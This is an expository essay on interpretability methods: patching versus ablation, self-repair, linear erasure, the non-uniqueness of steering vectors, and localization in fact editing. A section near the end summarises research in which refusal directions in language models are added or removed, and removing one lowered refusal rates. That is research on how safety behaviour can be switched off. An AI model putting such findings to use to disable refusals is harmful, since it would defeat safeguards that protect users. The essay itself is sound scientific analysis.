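The philosopher J. L. Mackie dealt with the same difficulty in a 1965 paper, "Causes and Conditions". In his example, investigators conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was not sufficient, since the fire also needed something flammable nearby and no working sprinkler. It was not necessary either, since a fire could have started in some other way. But it was an indispensable part of one set of conditions that were together sufficient. Mackie called this an INUS condition, an *insufficient* but *non-redundant* part of an *unnecessary* but *sufficient* condition.

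Suppose a model shows a behaviour if components A and B are both active, or if C and D are both active. A is then an INUS condition, and the result of testing A depends on what else is active.

| Active at the start | Change | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | Activate A | Stays off |
| B | Activate A | Starts |
| A and B | Disable A | Stops |
| A, B, C and D | Disable A | Continues |

A researcher who ran only the first and last of these experiments would get two null results and might dismiss A as irrelevant, even though A determines the outcome in the other two experiments.

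Mackie also held that A caused an effect on a particular occasion only if no sufficient set without A was complete at the time. Under this requirement, neither A nor C counts as a cause when all four components are active. This is awkward for interpretability, because a trained network may run both routes on every prompt, and a researcher will usually want to say that both contribute. Patching a site downstream of both routes doesn't resolve this problem, since the patch works whichever route was active in the donor run.

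### Patching measures a contrast, ablation a level

Even in a very simple network, patching and ablation measure different quantities. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, considers a network in which each component adds its own term to the residual stream and the readout is linear. Write c_i(x) for the amount that component i adds to the score on prompt x. A positive score gives the donor's answer and a negative score gives the receiver's. If the other components stay as they are, the effects on the receiver's score are:

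patching component i: c_i(donor) − c_i(receiver)

ablating component i to zero: −c_i(receiver)

The patching effect depends on how much a component's contribution differs between the two prompts, while the ablation effect depends only on its contribution on the receiver prompt, so neither effect limits the size of the other. A component that adds 5 on both prompts has a patching effect of 0 and an ablation effect of −5. One that adds 5 on the donor prompt and 0 on the receiver prompt has a patching effect of 5 and an ablation effect of 0.

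Khemais uses this to construct networks in which every component is sufficient and none is necessary. In the three-component version, each component adds 1 on the donor prompt and −0.5 on the receiver prompt, and a constant adds 0.5.

| Run | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor, untouched | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | Donor's |
| Receiver, untouched | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | Receiver's |
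| Receiver, patch one | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Donor's |
| Receiver, ablate one | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Receiver's |
| Receiver, ablate all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Donor's |

Ablating one component in the donor run only lowers the score from 3.5 to 2.5, so no single component is necessary for the donor's answer either. This addresses the concern that the comparison may be unfair because the patch tests what produces the donor's answer, while the ablation in the receiver run tests what sustains the receiver's.

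Noising, which here copies one receiver value into the donor run, lowers the score from 3.5 to 2. This change of 1.5 is the same size as the change from denoising, because both measure the contrast. In a purely additive network, the only reason one method can change the answer when the other doesn't is that the two runs start at different distances from the decision boundary.

Khemais also tested small trained transformers. Each prompt lists three pairs of symbols, then gives a marker and one more symbol, and the model must return the partner of the right key. The marker shows whether the last symbol is the key itself or a disguised key that the model must decode with a fixed substitution. In one network, a search found a single sufficient site, the output of the first layer's MLP. Patching it had a median recovery of 1.04 on 20 new pairs of prompts and changed the model's top answer 85%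 of the time. After Khemais edited the weights to ablate the same site, the network still answered 57% of the receiver-type prompts correctly. In nearly all its errors, the network still looked up a partner but used the disguised key without decoding it.

So the site was sufficient, but the network could often produce the correct output without it, though the fall in accuracy to 57% is not negligible. Some of the remaining accuracy may also be due to incomplete removal, because Khemais's usual method deletes only enough directions to cover 90% of the variation between the two prompt types.

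Khemais takes a recovery above 1 as a sign of redundancy. The construction doesn't support this, since patching one of its three components closes only a third (1.5/4.5) of the gap. In an additive network, recovery exceeds 1 only if the unpatched components combined favour the donor's answer less on the donor prompt than on the receiver prompt.

Real components also affect one another. Ablating an attention head, for example, changes the input to the MLP in the same layer and therefore the MLP's output. Across 39 combinations of ablated components, Khemais found that the larger this interaction was, the worse the additive model predicted the network's answers (rank correlation −0.83). Interactions also complicate patching. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) that the effect usually credited to a patched component also includes its interactions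 with the states of other components. In a well-studied GPT-2 circuit, these interactions hide some components and make others look more important than they are.

### How self-repair hides a component's contribution

Self-repair occurs when other components compensate for an ablated one. The classic example comes from prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to a group of attention heads that copy the correct name to the output, which they called name movers. When they ablated the name movers, other heads, which they called backup name movers, did much of the copying instead.

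Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation between whole layers in 2023 and named it the Hydra effect. According to Heimersheim and Nanda's summary of that study, when a component that contributes X to a logit is removed, the rest of the network makes up about 0.7X. Ablating the component therefore still changes the logit, but only by about 0.3X.

Compensation can be larger than that. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small. The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this rise mattered, they removed the name movers again while holding the backups at their values from the intact model, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much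 damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Single ablations therefore understate the importance of both groups, because the backups compensate when the name movers are ablated and have little effect while the name movers are intact. Gong and colleagues prove that, in the extreme case, a dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component.

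They solve this by ablating each of the other heads twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and ranking the heads by how much the effect of ablating them grows. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead began by removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage their removal does.

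Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divide the compensation on the same task into parts. Let D be the direct contribution that the ablation removes, and H the resulting fall in the logit difference. Then:

H = D − R − B − N

R comes from copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a name that earlier heads have promoted. When the earlier heads promote the name less, these heads lower its score less. B is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLPs, and N is the change due to the final normalisation. When Gupta and colleagues ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, the compensation totalled 0.97 logits, including 0.32 from R and 0.51 from B.

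They then removed roughly equal contributions from six Pythia models, a family whose members differ in size but share the same training data. They also repeated each ablation while holding the main backup and copy-suppression heads at their intact values. Four of the six models illustrate the pattern:

| Parameters | Contribution removed (D) | Fall in logit difference (H) | Fall with responding heads held fixed |
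|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, the heads supplied nearly a fifth of the total logit difference of about 4.3, yet ablating them slightly improved the logit difference. A researcher who ran only the ablation would have reported that the heads don't matter. A null ablation result can therefore mean that the rest of the network compensated, and one way to test for this is to hold the responding heads fixed.

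In the largest model, about two thirds of the removed contribution reached the output. A second model family, OPT, showed the same trend, so ablations may be more informative in larger models. But the evidence comes from one task with template prompts, and the largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, far fewer than current frontier models.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that "repair" is the wrong word, because the compensating components already oppose the ablated one in the intact model and ablation only releases that opposition. Copy suppression clearly fits this account. To test this account more widely, they asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the effect on the answer.

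They then gradually weakened the signal in those neurons. If backups switch on when a component fails, their contribution should stay flat and then jump. For 68 of the 81 downstream units tested, the contribution changed linearly, and for 52 of those 68 the slope was in the direction that opposes the ablated neurons. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task also changed linearly, all in the opposing direction.

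Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 units because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for other units. It is also hard to tell a straight line from a gentle curve over a limited range. Still, the backup heads in Gong and colleagues' experiment contributed 0.57 before anyone removed anything, so they were not fully dormant either.

The dispute affects how researchers look for compensation. If compensating components are always active, researchers should be able to find them without ablating anything. Ahmad and colleagues were able to partly predict the strength of the opposition from the model's weights alone. A component-by-component search of the intact model would miss a fully dormant backup. On either account, a null ablation result is poor evidence that the intact model does not use the component.

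### What counts as removal

Setting a neuron to zero often doesn't remove its signal, though we have assumed so far that ablation does. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one. The midpoint, 4, doesn't indicate which statement the model was given, whereas 0 is far below the value for the false one.

Ahmad and colleagues express this as a dose. If m is the midpoint, v is the value that the experimenter sets, and Δ is the activation on the matching statement minus the activation on the current one, then:

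λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose λ of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the signal, and −1 swaps in the value from the matching statement. Zeroing the neuron on the true statement gives λ = 2 × 4/(3 − 5) = −4, which is a signal for "false" at four times the normal strength. On the false statement, λ is +4, so the "ablation" makes the original signal four times as strong. Replacing the activation with the dataset average avoids this only when the average is close to the pair's midpoint. Zeroing and resampling from other prompts can lead to different conclusions about whether the same group of neurons matters.

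Another problem is that deleting a direction may leave the same information elsewhere in the layer. In a common experiment, researchers train a probe to read some property from the internal state h, delete the probe's direction u by replacing h with h − (h · u)u, and measure the model's accuracy. They often take a large fall in accuracy as evidence that the model needs the property, and no fall as evidence that it doesn't. Both conclusions assume that the deletion removed the property. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, checked this by training a new probe on the altered states.

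Jiang trained four-layer models of five architectures on three tasks: tracking whether a string has contained an odd or even number of 1s so far (parity), a running product of permutations, and how deeply brackets are nested. In 58 of 60 runs, after one direction was deleted, a new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original. In a transformer trained on brackets, accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the deletion. In a parity model with the Mamba architecture, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, it went from 0.987 to 0.988.

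Suppose the state stores a property y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y perfectly from the second copy. The model's accuracy collapses if the rest of the model uses the first copy, and doesn't change if it uses the second. Since y is still present in both cases, neither result shows whether the model needs y.

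Jiang therefore kept training probes and deleting their directions, one at a time, until no new probe beat chance or the number of deletions reached a limit. Jiang then deleted all of those directions from the running model and compared the damage with that from deleting an equal number of random directions. The score is the fraction of above-chance accuracy lost, (clean − ablated)/(clean − chance), so 1 means the model has fallen to chance.

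On parity and permutations, deleting a single direction cost the small models at most 0.05. Deleting the full set cost between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while random directions cost no more than 0.04. (An appendix also gives single-direction losses of 19% and 32% for two of the parity models. These don't fit the stated range, so the contrast may be less stark than it looks.)

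Jiang then fine-tuned two small pretrained models on parity. Erasure lowered relative accuracy by 0.71 in Pythia-160M and 0.89 in Mamba-130M, while erasing random directions lowered it by 0.024 and 0.013. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.19. The erasure was also incomplete. After Jiang deleted up to 256 of the 768 dimensions, new probes still averaged 0.54 and 0.64, where chance is 0.5. Probes fell to chance in only 4 of the 16 runs across parity and brackets.

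Jiang also patched the late layers of Mamba-130M. Together, the parity experiments give very different impressions of nearly the same site:

| Intervention in Mamba-130M | Layer (of 0 to 23) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the whole state at the answer position | 23 | Recovery 1.000 |
| Patch the whole state at the answer position | 22 | Recovery 0.975 |
| Delete the probe's direction | 23 | Relative loss 0.0002 |
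| Delete up to 256 probe directions | 22 or 23 | Relative loss 0.89 |
| Delete 256 random directions | 22 or 23 | Relative loss 0.013 |

The recovery at layer 23 is guaranteed, because only the readout follows. At layer 22, one more layer still processes the receiver's earlier tokens, yet recovery is almost complete. Deleting the probe's direction at layer 22, or up to 32 of the directions along which the state varies most, did little damage. The larger erasure suggests that the site is necessary, though a researcher who had run only the smaller deletions would conclude that it is sufficient but unnecessary.

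Deleting the probe's direction at layer 23 changed almost nothing, partly because that direction carried no more of the state's variation than a random one. Jiang traces this to a standard step in training probes that rescales every coordinate to the same spread. Converting the probe back to the original scale can then give most of the weight to coordinates that hardly vary.

The effect of deleting a probe's direction also depends on the layer. On brackets, the probe was most accurate at the last layer of Mamba-130M, but deleting its direction there reduced performance by only 0.7%, compared with 46% at layer 19. Ablating only the layer where the probe was most accurate would have missed nearly all of the effect.

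The large losses on parity need the same caution as a successful late patch. Most of those erasures were in or near the last layer, where the model's own readout is usually close to linear. If no linear function can recover the answer from the state, a model with a linear readout must fail, however it computed the answer. Complete linear erasure just before the readout therefore makes a site look necessary in any such model, much as patching a complete cut makes it look sufficient.

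The bracket results are more informative because Jiang erased earlier layers. In the four-layer transformer, deleting 32 directions after the first layer cost 0.83, against 0.04 for random directions. (At larger numbers of deletions the comparison weakens. In Pythia-160M, the erasure on brackets cost 0.92, but random directions alone cost 0.42.)

One run seems to contradict the argument about the readout. In a four-layer Mamba model trained on parity, erasing 23 directions from the last layer lowered a new probe's score to 0.514, yet the model lost no accuracy. The normalisation before the readout may have recovered something that a linear probe could not, or the new probe may have missed a direction that the readout used. In the second case, the erasure was incomplete even though it passed Jiang's test.

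Linear erasure can also leave a property intact in nonlinear form. Suppose two coordinates a and b are each +1 or −1 at random, and the property is their product. Both coordinates average zero whether the product is +1 or −1, so the best-fitting logistic regression, the kind of probe Jiang used, gives them no weight. A later MLP could still recover the property by multiplying them. Jiang's nonlinear probes scored barely higher than linear ones, but that comparison used intact states, where the linear probes were already almost perfect. It is therefore weak evidence of what survives erasure. Jiang also notes earlier work in which blocking one kind of nonlinear probe did not block another.

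Erasure can also remove too much, because the directions that probes find may carry other information that the model uses. Deleting random directions controls for the number of directions removed, but not for how heavily the model relies on them. A large loss after erasure therefore shows that the model uses something in those directions, which may not be the property the probe detects.

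## How many directions at one layer can produce the same behaviour

After the last layer, an experimenter can add almost any vector at right angles to the readout direction without affecting a logit difference. Earlier layers have no fixed readout direction, because attention heads and MLPs still have to process the state. The gradient of the logit difference with respect to the state is a local substitute, and small changes at right angles to it leave the logit difference almost unchanged.

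### The null-space argument

Let h be the residual stream at some layer and position, with d dimensions, and let F be the rest of the network, which turns h into logits. The Jacobian J is the matrix of partial derivatives of F at h. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in logit i per unit change in coordinate j. For a small push v:

F(h + v) ≈ F(h) + Jv

The null space of J is the set of vectors u for which Ju = 0. For any such u, J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv, so v and v + u have the same first-order effect on every logit. The null space has d − rank(J) dimensions, so if the rank is below d, infinitely many vectors have the same first-order effect as v.

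*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) uses this argument to prove that a model's outputs do not determine a unique steering vector. The proof ignores terms that grow with the square of the steering strength, so it is only approximate when the steering is strong.

Since Ju = 0, u does nothing alone. All vectors that match v share the same active part, the component at right angles to the null space, and differ only in their inert part, the component within it. The active part is the shortest of these vectors, so asking for the shortest vector that works at a given state removes this kind of non-uniqueness.

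### The choice of measure

The size of the null space depends on what the experimenter measures. For a single logit difference, such as "Paris" minus "Rome", the relevant derivative is one row of J minus another. Unless the two rows are identical, this derivative has a null space of d − 1 dimensions. With m such differences, the null space has at least d − m dimensions. But GPT-2 small has 50,257 logits and only 768 dimensions, so J could have rank 768. If it does, only the zero vector leaves every logit unchanged.

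Suppose the state has three numbers, which are also the logits of "Paris", "Rome" and "London". It starts at (0, 1, 0), and the steering vector v is (2, 0, 0).

| Push | Paris | Rome | London | Paris − Rome | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Rome |
| v | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Paris |
| v + (0, 0, 5) | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | London |
| v + (3, 3, 0) | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Paris |
| v + (3, 3, 3) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | Paris |

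All four pushes are equivalent if we compare only the logit difference. The second differs from the others if we compare answers, because the model now answers "London". Only v and v + (3, 3, 3) give the same probabilities, since raising every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding (3, 3, 0) instead cuts the probability of "London" from 9% to 0.5%. No two pushes give the same logits.

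### Nearly inert directions in real models

In trained models, many directions have almost no effect, but few have exactly none. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) calculated exact Jacobians for three models on 1,000 passages of text. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single layer is typically between a hundred and a million times more sensitive to its strongest direction than to its weakest. Because the ratio is finite, no layer erases a direction completely.

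Fernando and Guitchounts also measured how a push at each layer affects the final residual stream, and summarised the result as an effective rank, an estimate of how many directions carry most of the effect. The effective rank was about 436 out of 4,096 for a push just before the last layer and 6.7 for one before the first. Their conclusion that only about seven directions survive the whole network is too strong, because effective rank measures how concentrated the sensitivity is. A push along a direction with a hundredth of the sensitivity can still have the same first-order effect if it is a hundred times as large.

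*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) measured sensitivity in the model's output probabilities instead. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the median number of effective directions was between 23 and 47, or about 1% of the state's dimensions. It was 8 to 13 in early layers and 37 to 97 in late ones. So when behaviour is measured by the whole output, a wider range of changes to the state can produce the same behaviour at an early layer than at a late one.

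The effective directions also change from prompt to prompt. For each of 50 concepts, Shafran and Geva calculated the direction that most promotes words associated with the concept on each prompt. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept on different prompts were almost at right angles. In later layers of most of the models, their cosine similarity was still below 0.2. A direction taken from another prompt was at most 40% as well aligned with the concept as the prompt's own best direction.

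The Jacobian can differ between prompts, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. For v + u to match v on a set of prompts, u must lie in the null space of every prompt's Jacobian. With one logit difference per prompt, n prompts leave at least d − n dimensions for u, where d is the dimension of the state. In a 4,096-dimensional state, 4,096 sufficiently varied prompts could therefore leave none. Venkatesh and Kurapath treat the null space as the same for every prompt in their proof. The proof shows only that many vectors are equivalent at one state, which is weaker than their claim about all prompts.

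Averaging the Jacobians doesn't solve the problem. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared single-prompt Jacobians with their average in four models and found that the average can look quite unlike any of them. If a direction raises a logit by 1 on half of all prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, its average effect is zero even though it changes the logit on every prompt.

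Examining the final readout matrix alone is also not enough. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in GPT-2 that write almost exclusively to directions this matrix maps to nearly zero. These neurons barely affect any logit directly, but they increase the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalisation shrinks everything else in it and the model becomes less confident.

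### Adding random vectors to a steering vector

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their theory by steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at the middle layer on five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they calculated v as the average difference between the model's states on 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, and generated random unit vectors u orthogonal to v. They steered the model with v and with v + u on 100 new prompts and scored the responses with automatic classifiers.

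Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, averaged 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen over ten random vectors per trait. Both averages are below 0.2, the study's cutoff for a negligible difference.

But v + u still contains v, so the experiment shows that steering still works when u is added to v, not that u would work alone. It doesn't even show that a very different direction works, unless u is long compared with v. If v has length 10 and u has length 1, the cosine between v and v + u is 10/√101 = 0.995, so the two point in almost the same direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath's formula for v doesn't fix its length, so this test could be very easy to pass.

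A second test, in an appendix, used a u as long as v and compared the logits directly. Across the ten combinations of model and trait, adding u to v moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as adding v alone had. These additions are therefore not in the null space of the full set of logits. If the trait scores stay the same, it is because the classifiers don't measure most of the change.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison, in which adding u moved the logits only 47% to 73% as far as replacing v with a random vector. But replacing v both removes v and adds the random vector. If these two effects are roughly at right angles, Pythagoras' theorem gives their combined size. For formality in Qwen, the predicted shift is √(43.7² + 40.9²) = 59.9, and the measured shift was 57.8. The prediction is within 15% of the measurement in all ten cases, so there is no sign that the orthogonal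 additions had an unusually small effect on the logits.

Other results are less uniform than the headline averages. When Venkatesh and Kurapath tried 50 random directions per trait, the average size of d exceeded their threshold for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama, at between 0.24 and 0.29. In another test it reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to noisier classifier scores, but d is calculated by dividing by the spread of the scores, so noise should tend to make it smaller.

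They also estimated the size of the null space from how the model's state varies over 200 prompts, and acknowledge that they did not check this estimate against the Jacobian. The two can differ, since the output may be very sensitive to a direction along which the state rarely varies. Also, if each prompt contributes one state, the 200 states can span at most 200 directions, so most of a 4,096-dimensional state would look inert in any model.

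The comparison of two extraction methods is more relevant to uniqueness because neither vector is built from the other. One vector was the average difference described above, and the other was the direction along which the states varied most. The cosines between them ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet d never exceeded about 0.25.

Two vectors with a cosine of −0.54 can both work, since each could be 61 or 62 degrees from a single effective direction, on opposite sides of it. But d between two steered conditions would also be small if neither vector moved the score much, so the result supports equivalence only where both vectors clearly changed the trait compared with no steering.

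### Hundreds of orthogonal vectors that make a model write code

An informal 2024 experiment avoided the problem of adding to a vector that already works. It used Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model with a 2,048-dimensional residual stream. It started with a vector of length 7 that, when added at layer 8, made the model respond in Python even to a question unrelated to programming.

The experimenter then used gradient descent to look for a second vector that produced the same average state at layer 16 on one prompt. After every step, the algorithm removed any component along the original vector, so the result had to be at right angles to it. Each later vector had to be at right angles to all the earlier ones.

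More than 800 of the resulting vectors made the model write code, mostly in Python, and they also worked on other prompts. Later vectors were unreliable, and after about 1,550 the search produced only vectors close to zero.

The search did not limit vector length, and the successful vectors were about 20 long. When the experimenter scaled some of them down to 7, the length of the original, the model gave its usual response. So the new vectors were not equivalent to the original at equal length. The search shows that over 800 orthogonal directions are sufficient to produce the behaviour if the vectors are long enough.

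One explanation is that all the vectors share a small component along a single code-writing direction g. Geometry limits how many can do so. If k vectors are at right angles to one another, the squares of their cosines with g add up to at most 1. If each cosine is at least c, then:

k × c² ≤ 1, so k ≤ 1/c²

In the online discussion of the experiment, one commenter first suggested that the vectors had cosines of about 0.3 with g, but at most 11 exactly orthogonal vectors can have cosines that large. 800 orthogonal vectors can't all have cosines above about 0.035 with g. At that cosine, a vector of length 20 has a component of only 0.7 along g.

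A component of 0.7 along g in a vector of length 20 corresponds to a cosine of 0.035, which is not much more than chance. The cosine between g and a random direction in 2,048 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.022. If a component of 0.7 were enough to produce code, about one in twenty random vectors of length 20 should produce it too. Nobody in the discussion reported testing this.

Averaging the vectors provides a stronger check. The plain average of the first 20 produced no code. If only the component along g mattered, this average would have worked, because its component along g is the average of the individual vectors' components. The average of 20 orthogonal vectors is much shorter than each of them (20/√20 ≈ 4.5, compared with 20), and averages rescaled to length 20 did produce code.

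We can compare these results with three simple accounts. In the first, only the component along g matters. In the second, each vector triggers code through its own mechanism, with its own threshold between 7 and 20. In the third, adding a vector of length 20 in any direction within the space spanned by these vectors triggers code.

| Push | Length | Code? | Shared direction | Separate thresholds | Length within the space |
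|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vector | 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same vector, scaled down | 7 | No | No | No | No |
| Plain average of 20 vectors | 4.5 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Average of 20, rescaled | 20 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Separate thresholds do not explain the last row, because each vector contributes only 4.5 to the rescaled average, less than the 7 at which single vectors failed. The third account fits every row. It also predicts that a vector would still produce code with its sign reversed, which would be easy to test. But these are a handful of informal observations, and a more complicated mixture of the accounts could also fit them.

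Participants in the discussion also suggested other explanations. The model might store a common concept such as code many times, so that it can use whichever copy interferes least with everything else. The experimenter doubted that this would take 800 copies. Each vector might instead promote a different word that usually appears in code, and the model then continues in the same style. Or the vectors might work only because they put the model in states that never occur on ordinary text, which would fit their unusual length.

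In a later analysis, the orthogonal pushes at layer 8 led to very similar states at layer 16, while random pushes did not. The layers in between are nonlinear and can turn very different inputs into similar outputs. The search optimised for this similarity, so the finding mainly confirms that the search worked. But it does suggest that the model is not writing code in 800 different ways, since the layers after 16 start from nearly the same state, however it was reached.

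### Cones and independent directions in refusal

Refusal is the behaviour for which researchers have examined this geometry most closely. An influential 2024 study by Andy Arditi and colleagues concluded that a single direction controls it. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found whole cones of directions instead. A cone here is the set of all combinations

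λ_1 b_1 + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ_i ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

where the vectors b_1 to b_N have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Every direction in the cone has to control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Control became less reliable as the number of dimensions grew, and in the Qwen family larger models supported more dimensions.

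A cone with two or more dimensions contains infinitely many directions, so no one direction is unique, but they could all work through a single mechanism. If the effect of a push depended only on its component along one direction g, five orthogonal vectors could each have a cosine of up to 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 with g. Any combination of them with non-negative weights would be at least as close to g as the furthest of the five. Such a cone would be weakest at its edges, which is consistent with Wollschläger and colleagues' finding that the edges tend to fail first.

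They found that removing one refusal direction also weakened an orthogonal one in later layers. Orthogonality therefore wasn't enough to show that the mechanisms were separate, so they looked for stronger evidence.

Their stricter criterion is representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if removing either one leaves the other's cosine with the model's state unchanged at every layer in a chosen set. For λ, with x_ℓ as the state at layer ℓ, the condition is:

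cos(x_ℓ, λ) = cos(x_ℓ with μ removed, λ)

The same must hold with λ and μ exchanged. Wollschläger and colleagues found several refusal directions that approximately satisfy this, although each new one had a weaker effect than the last. Intervening on several together had a larger effect than intervening on one, which is hard to explain if they all describe the same thing.

Still, two directions that are independent in this sense can act through the same later step. In the network with two routes, removing a1 leaves a2 unchanged, but both contribute to h. Wollschläger and colleagues also optimised all their directions towards the same target responses, which they acknowledge may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

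*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) derived 11 directions from sets of prompts that represent different reasons for not complying, including harmful requests, incomplete questions, and requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles.

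Adding almost any of these directions made the model refuse more, on harmful and harmless prompts alike. In Gemma, refusal rates rose from 50% to between 92% and 100% on both kinds of prompt. Joad and colleagues describe the directions as one shared control knob. The exceptions included the direction for incomplete questions, which left refusal rates in Qwen at about 50%, where they had started. Differences between directions are also hard to see when refusal rates are near 100%, although the overall pattern was similar when the directions were added at lower strengths.

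The cosines suggest that the directions share a component. If 11 vectors of equal length all had cosines of 0.5 with one another, each would have a cosine of 0.74 with their average. Joad and colleagues examined the overlap in more detail using sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's internal state into many simpler features. They found that the directions shared a core of features and differed in others that were specific to a topic or style.

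Those differences affected the wording of the refusals. One direction made the model stress that it isn't human, while another produced short expressions of confusion. The directions are therefore nearly interchangeable when measured by whether the model refuses, but not by how it refuses.

The directions were also less interchangeable when Joad and colleagues removed them. After they removed the direction for harmful requests, refusal remained at roughly 30% to 50% on prompts where the reason for not complying was unrelated to safety. A researcher who had only added directions would have missed this and might have concluded that refusal has a single cause.

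In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) asked how many directions are needed to reliably produce or prevent refusal. They count a behaviour as one-dimensional if one direction is enough and adding more brings little improvement. Refusals of harmful requests met this standard in both models they tested. However, several ways of extracting a direction gave different vectors that controlled refusal comparably well. A behaviour can therefore be one-dimensional in their sense without having a unique direction.

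Intervening on five dimensions failed when the model was instructed to refuse every request. The intervention had little effect on these refusals in Llama-3.1-8B and made the responses incoherent in Qwen2.5-3B. Wang and colleagues conclude that this kind of refusal has a richer geometry. Their experiments show that the two kinds of refusal differ, but they tested only the subspaces produced by three standard extraction methods, so a different set of five directions, or even a single direction, might still work.

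### One mechanism or several

Many directions may produce the same behaviour because they all act on one mechanism. A researcher who reports one of these directions has then found the mechanism and only needs to avoid calling the direction unique. But the directions may instead act on separate mechanisms, and a researcher who studies only one mechanism will then misunderstand how the model behaves when the others are active.

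The null-space argument produces only the first situation, because all the equivalent vectors have the same active part. The code vectors also look mostly like the first, since the states are so similar by layer 16. Refusal seems to involve both, with a shared core that most directions affect and additional components that matter for particular kinds of request.

Geometry alone cannot always distinguish the two. In the network with two routes, the pushes (3, 0) and (0, 3) both work. They differ by (3, −3), which has no effect on the sum a1 + a2, so by the null-space argument they are two descriptions of the same push. A network in which one component reads both numbers and passes on their sum has the same Jacobian and gives the same result in every steering experiment on a1 and a2.

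The difference appears only when an experimenter disables a later part of the network. In the network with a single component, disabling that component stops both pushes from working. In the network with two routes, cutting the connection from a1 to h stops the push (3, 0) from working but doesn't affect (0, 3).

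## How many heads, neuron groups and layers can produce the same behaviour

An experimenter can also try the same intervention on another attention head, group of neurons or layer. If the behaviour changes in the same way, the first site is not the only one that can control it. The first intervention's success is then weaker evidence that the behaviour is located at that site.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

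This problem came up early in work on factual recall. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to apply ROME, an editing method that makes a small change to the output weights of one MLP so that the model gives a new answer to a factual prompt. The edits worked in the early-to-middle layers that tracing had identified, so it seemed likely that they worked because the facts were stored there.

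Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this supposition one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. They traced each fact, then used ROME to replace it at nine different layers in turn. If p is the probability of the new, false answer, the score for an edit is:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

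An edit that raises p from 0.02 to 0.98 scores 0.96/0.98 = 0.98.

If edits work by changing the place where a fact is stored, a fact with a strong tracing effect at some layer should be easier to edit there. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding tracing effects as a predictor raised this to 94.8%.

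Edits had an average score above 96% at every tested layer except the last. The last layer differs because ROME targets its edit at the last token of the subject's name, and no attention heads come after that layer's MLP to carry the change to the answer position.

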